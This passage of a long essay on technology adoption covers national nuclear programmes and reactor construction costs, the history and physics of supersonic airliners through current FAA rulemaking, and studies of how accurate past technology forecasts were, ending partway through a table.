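Italy was at least as short of fuel as France in 1974, and its government also planned a large reactor fleet, but weak governments and local resistance meant that it built little. When the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, Italy had four reactors, which had never supplied more than about 5% of its electricity. Italian citizens can force a referendum to repeal a law by collecting half a million signatures, which French citizens could not do. In 1987 Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, and 70% to 80% took the anti-nuclear side on each. The government had shut all four reactors by 1990. A later government estimated that this withdrawal had cost more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. Italy has since bought much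 of its electricity from neighbouring countries, including power from French reactors.

South Korea began its nuclear program under a military-backed government in the early 1970s by buying a complete reactor from Westinghouse. It had almost no oil or gas, and a single state utility owned the reactors. The utility bought American technology in the 1980s and developed it into a Korean design. Reactors supplied about half the country's electricity by 1987, though the share fell as the economy grew. The government later aimed for about 60%, but AI Impacts reports that this plan stalled at about 30% after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts. President Moon Jae-in promised in 2017 to phase out nuclear power, but his successor reversed the policy in 2022.

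China's central government approves each reactor, and state companies build them. The government froze approvals after Fukushima and resumed them in 2012, for coastal sites only. It has recently approved about ten reactors a year. China now produces more nuclear electricity than France, but reactors supply less than 5% of China's electricity because the country uses so much, mostly from coal.

| Country | Who decided | Highest share of electricity | Share in 2024 |
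|---|---|---|---|
| France | Prime minister, state engineers and one state utility | almost 80% | about 67% |
| Germany | Utilities, state governments and courts, then national coalitions | about a third (West Germany) | 0 |
| Italy | Voters in two referendums | about 5% | 0 |
| South Korea | Presidents and one state utility | about 53% | about 32% |
| China | Central government and state companies | about 5% | under 5% |

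France and South Korea both had concentrated political power and little fuel of their own. Italy also lacked fuel, but its government could not impose a plan, so the shortage did not have the same effect. China has had the most concentrated political power, but it had abundant coal and began its nuclear program late, with an electricity system that was doubling every decade.

### Did costs rise everywhere?

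American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them. If costs rose this way in every country, something in the technology is probably responsible; otherwise, the cause is probably American institutions.

France looks like the best test because its programme had advantages that American reactors lacked, but Grubler found that French costs still rose. EDF had not published the costs of individual reactors, so he estimated them from its yearly spending and the time each reactor took to build.

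| French reactors | Number | Average months to build | Cost per kW (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW, first series | 6 | 63 | 4,900 |
| 900 MW, second series | 18 | 65 | 5,500 |
| 900 MW, third series | 10 | 67 | 6,500 |
| 1,300 MW, first series | 8 | 78 | 6,900 |
| 1,300 MW, second series | 12 | 90 | 8,400 |
| 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 | 11,000 to 13,300 |

Grubler's yearly cost estimates rise 2.5-fold, from about 4,000 francs to 10,000, or almost threefold if the 1,500 MW reactors are included. Since 58 reactors is nearly six doublings from the first, a 2.5-fold rise means costs went up about 17% with each doubling, a learning rate of −17%. He blames the rise on the French repeatedly changing a design that worked. EDF wanted bigger units, manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the atomic energy agency wanted a wholly French reactor. He thinks safety improvements mattered little.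 French nuclear electricity still stayed competitive, at about 0.2 francs (three US cents) per kilowatt-hour over the whole programme, because running costs were low and steady.

France's state audit court published EDF's actual spending in 2012. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used these figures in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (2015) and found that costs rose about 1.5 times between the first French reactor and the last, against about sevenfold in the United States. The French increase implies a learning rate of about −7%. The paper also found that reactors with better safety records cost more, contrary to Grubler's view. The figures came out late because centralised decision-making, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note, shielded the programme's costs from public scrutiny.

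*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) combined the French records with American ones. A French pair that started up in 1980 cost €920 per kilowatt, and a pair finished in 2000 cost €2,200. American costs rose fourteenfold, from €600 in 1972 to €8,500 for Shoreham in 1989. The French increase here is about 2.4 times, rather than 1.5, because the 2000 pair, at Chooz, cost more than the last pair France built.

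They also found that a second reactor of the same model cost about 12% less than the first when the same firm managed construction of both. Experience with other models did not cut costs and was associated with longer construction times. This explains how French costs could rise even as engineers learned, because EDF kept moving to new models before it had gained the full savings from repeating the old ones.

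One study of 286 reactors in six countries tested whether standardisation sped up construction. It scored each country in each year by adding up the squares of each model's share of the reactors under construction, so a country building only one model scores 1. South Korea averaged 0.67 and built a reactor in 4.9 years, while the United States averaged 0.15 and took 9.3 years. But Britain scored highest, at 0.86, and took 8.6 years. A country that builds one or two reactors at a time can score high without gaining much from repetition.

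Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled the widest data set, which covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear group that employed Lovering and Nordhaus, concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Its main example is South Korea, where costs fell almost continuously.

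Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that costs had fallen since the 1970s in only one of the seven countries, South Korea, and that its figures were unaudited and came from the utility that built the reactors. They also pointed out that the French audit court had left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs and part of the interest, so a programme costing €106 billion appeared to cost €73 billion.

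The missing engineering costs do not much affect the French trend. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel obtained them from EDF and added them back, and the increase they found in France is still a small fraction of the American one. The objection that overnight costs exclude interest is stronger, because no utility can build a reactor overnight. But including interest widens the gap between the countries. Interest added about 28% to overnight costs in France. In the United States it made up 46% of the total on average, according to *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, so it added about 85% to overnight costs.

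Gilbert and colleagues also doubt the Korean record, because the number of Korean reactors varies between 24 and 28 across the study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. Even the latest Korean reactors, at around $2,000 per kilowatt, cost no less than reactors that other countries began in the 1970s. A partial check on the Korean figures comes from a 2009 deal in which a Korean consortium agreed to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates for about $20 billion, or $3,600 per kilowatt. All four were running by 2024, though two Korean state companies went to arbitration in 2025 over more than $1 billion of extra costs. So Korean firms probably do build reactors for much less than American firms, but not as cheaply as their domestic figures suggest. The evidence for China is thinner. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* gives about $2,300 per kilowatt, without interest, for both Korean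 and Chinese reactors in 2015.

The two camps agree more than their tone suggests. Nordhaus argues in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that policies and institutions drive costs more than the technology does, and Koomey and colleagues say that each country has its own cost trend, which depends on its institutions and laws. Koomey and colleagues are right that the problem was not just American, since costs rose in most countries after 1970. But physics cannot explain why the same kind of reactor became perhaps two or three times as expensive in France and seven to fourteen times as expensive in the United States.

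### Why growth slowed in most countries at once

National choices also changed nuclear power's share of the world's electricity. If the United States, Germany and Italy had all matched France's share in 2000, reactors would have supplied about a third of the world's electricity that year instead of about a sixth. That is an upper limit, because a very high share is expensive. Demand falls at night and at weekends, so French reactors have to run below capacity more often than American ones and spread their construction costs over less electricity.

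But construction also slowed in countries that had not turned against nuclear power. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that costs in the same seven countries stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, and that construction stalled. Reactor starts worldwide peaked in 1976, before Three Mile Island. In Lang's view, this disrupted a transition away from fossil fuels that would otherwise have continued.

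Some causes were common to all these countries. Slower growth in electricity demand ended the American ordering boom and later left even France with too many power stations, and France cut back its orders after 1981. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that reactors outside the United States took about 15% longer to build after the Three Mile Island accident, and that reactors in all six countries took about 21% longer after the Chernobyl accident. From the 1990s many governments opened electricity to competition, and private investors preferred gas plants, which a company could plan and build in about two years.

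France's later record suggests that a country can also lose the ability to build cheaply. In 2007, EDF began building Flamanville 3, the first reactor it had started since the early 1990s, to a new and more complex design. According to ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025), it took 17 years to reach the grid, partly because the industry had lost expertise. NEI Magazine's *France's nuclear ambitions face hurdles* gives its cost as €22.6 billion with financing, compared with a first estimate of €3.3 billion. France still had a dominant state-owned utility and a government that favoured reactors, but these did not make up for the years without construction.

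Countries could afford to refuse nuclear power because other technologies do nearly the same job at nearly the same cost. Refusing it cost Germany between 0.1% and 0.25% of its national income each year. Dafoe expects competition to force holdouts to adopt a useful technology, but this loss was too small to change Germany's decision, and Italy could import electricity from its neighbours.

### Reversals since 2025

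Several governments have recently changed course, citing climate targets, Russian gas and the electricity needs of data centres. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Two of its seven reactors can now run until 2035, but the other five have closed, two of them after the vote.

Taiwan's parliament voted in May 2025 to let reactors run for up to 20 years longer, four days before the country's last one shut. In a referendum that August, about 74% of voters supported restarting it, but the 4.3 million votes in favor fell short of the 5 million required by law.

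Japan got almost 30% of its electricity from reactors before Fukushima and shut all of them afterwards. In February 2025 its government dropped a commitment to rely on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of about 20% of electricity by 2040. In January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the fifteenth to return of the 54 Japan had before the accident. That same month, South Korea's government under President Lee Jae-myung confirmed plans for two more large reactors.

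Italy's Senate gave final approval to a return to nuclear power on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, but does not yet permit anyone to build a reactor (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026) reports that ministers want small modular reactors, which supporters expect to be quicker to build than large ones. No Western country has one in commercial operation yet. Italian opponents can still try to collect the half a million signatures needed for a third referendum.

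## What stopped the supersonic airliner?

In the late 1960s sixteen airlines held options to buy 74 Concordes, and 26 had reserved 122 of a larger supersonic transport (SST) that Boeing was designing. Boeing expected SSTs to take the passengers of its 747 jumbo jet, and partly for that reason it put the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that airlines could load freight through the nose. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes. Boeing never finished a prototype of its SST, and the 747 stayed in service longer than Concorde.

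### Why flying faster than sound takes so much fuel

Pressure waves travel ahead of an ordinary airliner at the speed of sound, so the air starts to move aside before the airliner arrives. Sound travels at about 760 miles an hour at sea level and about 660 in the cold air where airliners cruise. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it.

Near Mach 1, the pressure waves an aircraft makes can no longer travel ahead of it. They pile up into shock waves, thin layers in which the air's pressure and temperature jump. Making shock waves takes energy, and this creates an extra force, called wave drag, that the engines must overcome. Wave drag begins at around Mach 0.8 because air speeds up as it passes over the wing and becomes supersonic there first. The drag coefficient, which adjusts for speed and air density, peaks near Mach 1 and then falls, but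 it stays above its subsonic level.

In level flight lift equals weight, so the ratio of lift to drag shows how much weight each pound of thrust can hold up. The 747's ratio was about 17.5 and Concorde's, at Mach 2, was about 7.5. Better design could have closed only part of this gap. Dietrich Küchemann, a German-born aerodynamicist whose work shaped Concorde's wing, gave a rule of thumb for the best ratio a designer could expect at Mach number M:

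best lift-to-drag ratio = 4(M + 3)/M

This gives 18 at the 747's speed of Mach 0.85 and 10 at Mach 2.

The fuel an airliner burns per seat for each mile is proportional to

weight per seat / (engine efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio).

Engine efficiency here means the share of the fuel's energy that goes into pushing the aircraft forward. Rough figures for the two aircraft are:

| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
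|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | Mach 2 | Mach 0.85 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Engine efficiency | 40% | 32% |
| Take-off weight per seat | 1.85 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes |

Concorde therefore burned nearly four times as much fuel per seat, even though its engines were more efficient. Much of its extra weight was fuel, which made up about half of its take-off weight on a long flight. Passengers and their bags made up about a twentieth, so 1% more fuel weighed as much as nine passengers. Concorde had just enough range to cross the Atlantic from London or Paris, but it could not cross the Pacific, where passengers would have saved the most time, without stopping.

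### How a sonic boom spreads

Shock waves come off a supersonic aircraft's nose, wings, engines and tail. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), they merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, so people on the ground usually hear a double bang. Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, which is how much it briefly raises the air pressure. Concorde's was about 2 pounds per square foot (psf). That is only a thousandth of normal air pressure, about the same as the change from going down two or three storeys in a lift, but it arrives within a few thousandths of a second.

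A supersonic aircraft produces a boom for as long as it flies faster than sound, not just when it "breaks the sound barrier", as many people think. The shock waves trail behind it in a cone, and everyone the cone passes over hears the boom. The affected strip of ground is roughly a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, or about 50 miles for Concorde. One supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would expose some 125,000 square miles to the boom. Flying higher weakens the boom but widens the strip, and a heavier aircraft makes a stronger boom.

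### The American programme

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. Mel Horwitch's history of the American SST, *Clipped Wings* (1982), describes how this pushed the United States to compete. On 4 June 1963 Pan American, then the leading American international airline, announced that it was taking options on Concordes. The next day President Kennedy told cadets at the Air Force Academy that the government would help to pay for an American supersonic airliner. He limited this help to $750 million and expected manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the cost. They objected, and the government eventually agreed to pay about 90%.

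Boeing and the engine maker General Electric won the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design competition at the end of 1966. Their aircraft was to carry about 300 people at Mach 2.7. Air friction at that speed would weaken the aluminium that Concorde used, so Boeing chose titanium, which few factories could work in large pieces. It also planned wings that swung forward for landing and back for cruising. The hinges proved so heavy that the aircraft could not have carried a useful load across the Atlantic. In 1968 Boeing replaced the swing wing with a fixed one and cut the seats to 234. The programme was in technical trouble before its opponents had much influence.

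In 1967 the FAA forecast that airlines would buy 500 American SSTs by 1990 if governments confined supersonic flight to the oceans, and about 1,200 if they did not. Its forecasters expected air travel to keep growing fast and fuel to stay cheap. Drawing on a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, they also assumed that travellers would pay for speed and would value an hour saved at about their hourly earnings. On these figures, royalties would have repaid the government by about the 300th sale.

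### Eight booms a day over Oklahoma City

The lower forecast existed because the FAA already knew that people disliked booms. From February to July 1964 it had Air Force jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, eight a day, all in daylight. The city was a favourable place for the test because an FAA centre and a large air base employed many of its residents. The average overpressure rose from about 1.1 psf in the first weeks to about 1.6 psf in the last.

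Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center questioned nearly 3,000 residents three times. The share who said they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from about 90% to 73%. The FAA also received more than 15,000 complaints and nearly 5,000 damage claims, mostly for cracked glass and plaster, and rejected most of the claims.

Both supporters and opponents of the SST could cite the result, since three-quarters of the city had accepted the booms and a quarter had not. The decline over the six months is harder to interpret because the booms were also getting stronger, so people may have been losing patience or reacting to louder bangs. Nobody learned how residents would respond to booms at night, which a commercial service would probably have produced. The result was still bad for airlines, because a route over ten million people would have left two or three million saying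 they could not live with the booms.

In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which used the Oklahoma City results in newspaper advertisements. The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1970 and adopted it in 1973. According to the FAA, researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency banned supersonic speed instead of limiting the noise.

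### Noise, ozone and the votes of 1971

A ban on supersonic flight over land did not reduce noise for people who lived near airports. A supersonic engine has to be narrow to keep drag down, so it pushes a small amount of air out very fast, and fast exhaust is loud. Richard Garwin, a physicist who led a White House review of the SST, advised President Nixon to end the programme in 1969. In 1970 he told Congress that an SST taking off would make as much noise beside the runway as 50 jumbo jets. Boeing replied in early 1971 that it could make the aircraft as quiet as new subsonic jets, but the changes would have added weight to a design that had no margin for it.

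The ozone argument came late. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told Congress that water vapour from a fleet of SSTs would thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and cause about 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, then identified a more serious danger in the nitrogen oxides from the engines. Nitric oxide destroys ozone in two steps:

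NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second step restores the nitric oxide, so one molecule can destroy many ozone molecules. Johnston calculated that 500 SSTs might destroy up to half of the ozone layer. A government study concluded in 1974 that a large fleet would need much cleaner engines. But Johnston's paper appeared in August 1971, five months after Congress voted, so the strongest environmental argument played no part in the decision.

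Economists attacked the subsidy for the SST. In 1970 a Senate opponent of the aircraft published statements from prominent economists, nearly all of whom opposed it. They included Milton Friedman, Paul Samuelson and John Kenneth Galbraith, who often disagreed with one another. They argued that private investors would pay for the aircraft if it was going to make money. The government answered that foreign sales would help the balance of payments. Critics pointed out that faster flights would also lead more Americans to spend money abroad.

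On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop paying for the SST, and six days later the Senate did the same, 51 to 46. The House changed its mind in May, but Boeing said that restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused. By then the government had spent about $1 billion.

If six members of the House or three senators had switched sides in March, the programme would have continued, so the cancellation passes Mokyr's test of a minimal rewrite. Horwitch puts much of the blame on the programme's managers, who were used to dealing with a small circle of officials and unprepared for a public fight. But the funding would have paid only for two prototypes. Boeing would have needed several billion dollars more to start production, and airlines would still have had to buy the aircraft.

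### Concorde and the Tu-144

Britain and France did not cancel Concorde. Britain's new Labour government wanted to in 1964, but the treaty with France had no withdrawal clause, and ministers feared that France would take them to the International Court of Justice. The two governments had expected development to cost between £150 million and £170 million, but they spent more than £1 billion.

Most airlines dropped out before Concorde entered service. United cancelled in October 1972, Pan American and Trans World Airlines on 31 January 1973, and most of the others soon after. Pan American said that Concorde carried fewer passengers over shorter distances than the new wide-body jets and would need much higher fares. That left two state-owned airlines, Air France and the future British Airways, each of which eventually flew seven Concordes.

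Concorde began service in January 1976 with flights from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. New York, the most valuable destination, kept it out until November 1977 because of its take-off noise. A London to Singapore route, which suffered because Malaysia and India objected to the sonic booms, closed in 1980. By the end of 1982 both airlines had given up nearly every regular route except those to the United States.

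British Airways found that its Concorde passengers, mostly executives, did not know what their tickets cost and guessed too high. It raised the fares and made an operating profit on the New York route for most of the next two decades. But it had paid only £16.5 million for its aircraft and spares in 1984. The profit therefore shows that a small group would pay for the running costs of supersonic flight, but not whether they would also have paid for the aircraft. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001 to a weak market, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003, when maintenance costs were rising.

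The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. Its makers faced neither a sceptical legislature nor a ban on flying over land, but it did worse than Concorde. One broke up at the Paris air show in 1973. The early version needed afterburners, which spray extra fuel into the exhaust, to hold its cruising speed, and this cut its range. The state airline Aeroflot began carrying passengers on it between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, in November 1977. It stopped after 55 flights, following the crash of an improved model on a test flight.

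### Bans, oil and jumbo jets

The ban on supersonic flight over land certainly hurt Concorde's sales. Five American airlines that flew mostly domestic routes (American, Braniff, Continental, Eastern and United) held 24 of the 74 options. The ban became final only after most of the cancellations, but airlines had seen the proposal in 1970, so it may well have influenced them. The ban does not explain why Pan American, Lufthansa, Japan Airlines and Qantas also withdrew, since they could have flown Concorde over oceans.

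The oil crisis came too late to explain the cancellations, since Pan American and Trans World withdrew nine months before the 1973 embargo.

By a rough calculation for 1972, fuel and ownership would have cost an airline about $80 more per seat on Concorde than on an early 747 for each crossing between London and New York, assuming that every seat was full. Fuel accounted for about $22 of this, since the 747 burned about 70 gallons per seat, Concorde would have burned about 200 gallons more, and fuel cost 11 cents a gallon. The bigger problem was the price of the aircraft. The British airline paid £115 million for five Concordes with spares, or about $560,000 a seat, when a 747 cost about $68,000 a seat. If owning an aircraft cost 10% of its price each year, and Concorde made two crossings a day to the 747's one, Concorde would have cost almost $60 more per seat to own for each crossing.

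Concorde saved about three and a half hours. By the FAA's method, that was worth $35 to a passenger earning $20,000 a year, nearly three times the average American wage. Only people earning more than about $45,000 would have thought the extra cost worthwhile, and there were too few of them to fill hundreds of aircraft. Cheap seats on wide-body jets were therefore the main reason Concorde failed to sell. The extra cost would have been even higher if it had included development, which taxpayers had already paid for.

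The same calculation gives a better result for Boeing's aircraft. By 1970 Boeing expected it to cost about $52 million, or $220,000 a seat. With a lift-to-drag ratio and engines as good as Concorde's, it would have burned about three times as much fuel per seat as a 747. The extra cost per crossing would have been about $27, less than the $35 that the time saved was worth, so the official forecast was not absurd given its assumptions.

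But Boeing planned to start deliveries around 1978. By 1980 jet fuel cost about 90 cents a gallon, and the extra fuel alone would have cost about $125 a seat. Wages had roughly doubled since 1972, but the time saved would still have been worth only perhaps $70 to the same passenger. Boeing would also have had to keep to its price, though Concorde's development cost had risen more than sixfold. If three senators had voted the other way, the United States would probably have built an SST that few airlines wanted because of the price of oil, just as few had wanted Concorde because of the price of the aircraft.

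Oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s, which allowed something close to a second test of whether a supersonic airliner could succeed. The historian Erik Conway describes it in *High-Speed Dreams* (2005). From 1990 NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, worked with Boeing and other firms on an airliner for 300 people at Mach 2.4. Their researchers cut nitrogen oxides sharply in laboratory tests of new combustors, which dealt with much of the ozone problem. But they could not make the aircraft both quiet enough at take-off and cheap enough to fly. Boeing cut back its involvement in 1998 and NASA ended the programme in 1999. This time Boeing acted because it judged that it could not sell the aircraft, not because Congress forced it to.

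### Supersonic flight without the boom

Two ways of avoiding the boom have since moved from theory to flight. One is to fly only slightly faster than sound, and the other is to change the aircraft's shape.

The first relies on an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, and the air is usually warmer near the ground. The lower part of a descending shock wave therefore runs ahead of the upper part, so the wave bends upwards. If the aircraft's speed over the ground is below the speed of sound at ground level, the shock wave turns back before it gets there. In still air the highest Mach number at which this works is

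cutoff Mach number = speed of sound at the ground / speed of sound at cruising height.

With the speeds given earlier, the limit is 760/660, or about Mach 1.15. Hot weather on the ground raises it. So does a headwind, because the aircraft can then fly faster through the air without moving faster over the ground. People below hear a low rumble, which NASA measured at about the level of background street noise.

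Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, demonstrated this with a small test aircraft, the XB-1, which first broke the sound barrier in January 2025. Aerospace America (2026) reports that a pilot kept it at the right speed and height by hand, and that the company plans to write software to control speed and height on its airliner, the Overture. The Overture is designed for Mach 1.7 over the sea but would have to stay between Mach 1.1 and 1.3 over land.

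Better engines or wings will not raise that limit much, because it depends on air temperature and wind. Ignoring climb and descent, an aircraft moving over the ground at 760 miles an hour would save about 70 minutes between New York and Los Angeles, a flight that takes an ordinary jet about four and a half hours, whereas Concorde saved three and a half hours on an Atlantic crossing. Drag is also near its worst around the speed of sound, so the shorter flight over land would not save fuel.

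Boeing and NASA measured Mach cutoff with microphones on a tall tower in Nevada in 1970, and the FAA remarked in 1973 that flights without a boom on the ground might one day be possible. The ban therefore blocked something engineers already knew about. They could still apply for special permission to test it, but DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) notes that the FAA has granted only four such permissions and that manufacturers' limited interest was one reason the rules stayed as they were. A firm in the 1970s would have gained little from an aircraft that burned far more fuel to save an hour.

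Shaping the aircraft so that its shock waves are weak and well spread out would allow higher speeds, because the waves do not merge on the way down and people hear a thump instead of a bang. Albert George and Richard Seebass of Cornell worked out much of the theory around 1970. NASA's X-59 has a long, thin nose for this reason and carries its engine on top. Aviation Week's *Inside NASA's X-59 Low-Boom Demonstrator* reports wind tunnel tests in which engines above the wing sent their shock waves upwards, though this position may reduce performance.

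The X-59 first flew in October 2025, nine years after Lockheed Martin won the contract (FlightGlobal, 2025). It went supersonic on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026), and a week later NASA (2026) announced that it had reached its intended speed and height, Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet. By 21 August it had made 25 flights, but nobody had yet measured how loud it was, because an ordinary supersonic jet flew beside it each time and its booms drowned out the X-59. NASA planned to start measuring the sound later in 2026, using a line of 125 recorders along 48 kilometres of the Mojave Desert (Aerospace America). After that, NASA will fly the X-59 over towns and ask residents what they think of the sound, as the FAA did in Oklahoma City.

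Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, admits that at speeds higher than the Overture can reach over land, the X-59 should be quieter than an ordinary supersonic design. But he says the data he has seen suggest that it gets much louder if its angle to the air changes even slightly. He has a rival product to sell, and the measurements will test his claim.

### Is the American ban over?

The 1973 ban has not yet ended. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it (Executive Order 14304). The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the FAA missed it and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. Public comments closed on 17 August, and on 25 August the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described the rule as pending.

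The proposal would let civil aircraft fly faster than sound over the United States as long as no boom stronger than 0.11 psf reaches the ground, about an eighteenth of the strength of Concorde's. Operators would have to convince the FAA that they could keep to this limit, but would no longer need permission for each test area. The FAA took the figure from NASA's measurements of Mach cutoff flights and from a 1980 study of faint booms that reached New England from Concorde flights out at sea. It marks the level at which only a rumble remains, not the level people would tolerate. AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) reports that the first flights would rely on Mach cutoff. Aircraft like the X-59 would benefit only if their thump also fell below 0.11 psf, because the FAA wants more research first.

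The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns against regulation, wants the final rule to go further. The environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club asked the FAA to keep the ban. De Vries (2026) reports in *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* that acoustics specialists object to the measure itself, because overpressure does not capture how loud or annoying a boom is. This is a fair criticism of a limit for shaped booms, which can be soft at a given overpressure if the pressure rises slowly. It matters less at 0.11 psf, where very little of the boom is left.

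A final rule would still not let airlines carry passengers on an Overture. The FAA must also set limits on take-off and landing noise, the problem that troubled Boeing in 1971 and NASA in the 1990s. It does not expect a manufacturer to apply for approval of a new airliner based on the present rule alone. On 30 June 2026 it announced plans to propose a second rule later in the year. The executive order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. The House passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to lift the ban for flights whose boom does not reach the ground, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

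Boom also has to build an engine. Rolls-Royce, which had been studying one for the Overture, withdrew in 2022, and Boom says that no existing engine would do. Wide fans make modern airliners quiet and economical, but a wide engine causes too much drag at Mach 1.7, so the designers must compromise. In *Introducing Symphony* (December 2022), Boom planned to fly the Overture in 2027 and have it approved in 2029. According to FlightGlobal, Boom still planned in April 2025 to test the engine's core that year, but it later moved the test to 2026 (*A Small Flame with Big Implications*). In June 2026 it was still aiming to deliver the first aircraft in 2029.

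To pay for the work, Boom is selling a version of the engine core as a gas turbine for data centres, and has $1.2 billion of orders for it. This gives the company a source of money that does not depend on Congress or airlines. United, American and Japan Airlines have ordered the Overture. However, United's order depends on the aircraft meeting the airline's requirements, and airlines gave up their options on Concorde easily.

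The Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers, fewer than Concorde, at about today's business-class fares. By Küchemann's rule, the best possible lift-to-drag ratio is about 11 at the Overture's speed and 10 at Concorde's, so flying more slowly helps only a little. Lighter materials and better engines should help more. Business-class passengers also take up more room than economy passengers on an ordinary jet, which narrows the gap in fuel per passenger. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary ones on the same routes.

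## What do the three cases teach about forecasting technology?

Most of the forecasts in the three case histories were far too high, but one was slightly too low.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | Electric cars would serve the towns and petrol cars the open road | Petrol cars had taken both markets by about 1912 |
| 1962 | 40 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 1980 | Utilities had 40 gigawatts by the end of 1976 |
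| 1967 | Airlines would buy 500 American SSTs by 1990, even if they could fly supersonically only over the oceans | Boeing never finished a prototype |
| 1972 | 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000 | 98 gigawatts |

The Atomic Energy Commission made both nuclear forecasts. The first was nearly right, but the one it made in the next decade was off by a factor of at least eight.

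### Where the forecasts went wrong

Airliners cruised at about 200 miles an hour in the mid-1930s and at nearly 600 by 1958. Extending that trend would have given about 1,450 miles an hour by 1976, the year Concorde entered service at about 1,350. So the trend was a good guide to what engineers could build. The mistake was to assume that airlines would keep buying faster planes after the price of extra speed had jumped.

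Utilities assumed that reactors would become cheaper with experience. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Forecasters kept making this error even though they could look up what earlier plants had cost.

Forecasters also tended to compare a future machine with its present rivals. Suppose a new technology costs 50% more than the old one and its cost falls by 5% a year. It will match the old one's cost in about eight years if that cost stays the same, but in nearly twenty if it falls by 3% a year. Petrol engines became able to cope with town traffic while electric car makers waited for a better battery, and wide-body jets made ordinary seats cheaper while Boeing was still redesigning its SST.

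The 1972 nuclear forecast assumed that electricity use would keep growing by 7% a year, which caused about a threefold error. The FAA misjudged demand for a different reason. It had to guess what people would pay for speed, and no airline had yet tried to sell speed at such a high price.

The forecasters often had a stake in the answer. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors as well as regulating them, and the FAA was running the SST programme when it forecast the aircraft's sales. This is a good reason to be suspicious of their forecasts, but it can't fully explain the errors. The commission had the same interest in 1962, when it made a good forecast for 1980. Utilities, which stood to lose money if the estimates were wrong, still ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967.

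### How often do technology forecasts fail?

Finding out how typical these errors are requires scoring a whole collection of old forecasts, including forgotten ones. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) scores predictions by Americans. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight reviewers judged 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century.

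The consultancy Bryce, under an earlier name, scored technology forecasts for the Pentagon. In 2012 one of its engineers, Carie Mullins, reported that a forecast's method and time horizon affected its accuracy more than most of its other features, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) gives results for the first 300 or so forecasts the firm scored. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), done for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies the same scoring method to forecasts at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory, scores forecasts from the 1990s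 about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions, 1890–1940 | It came true or was on the way | Under 50% |
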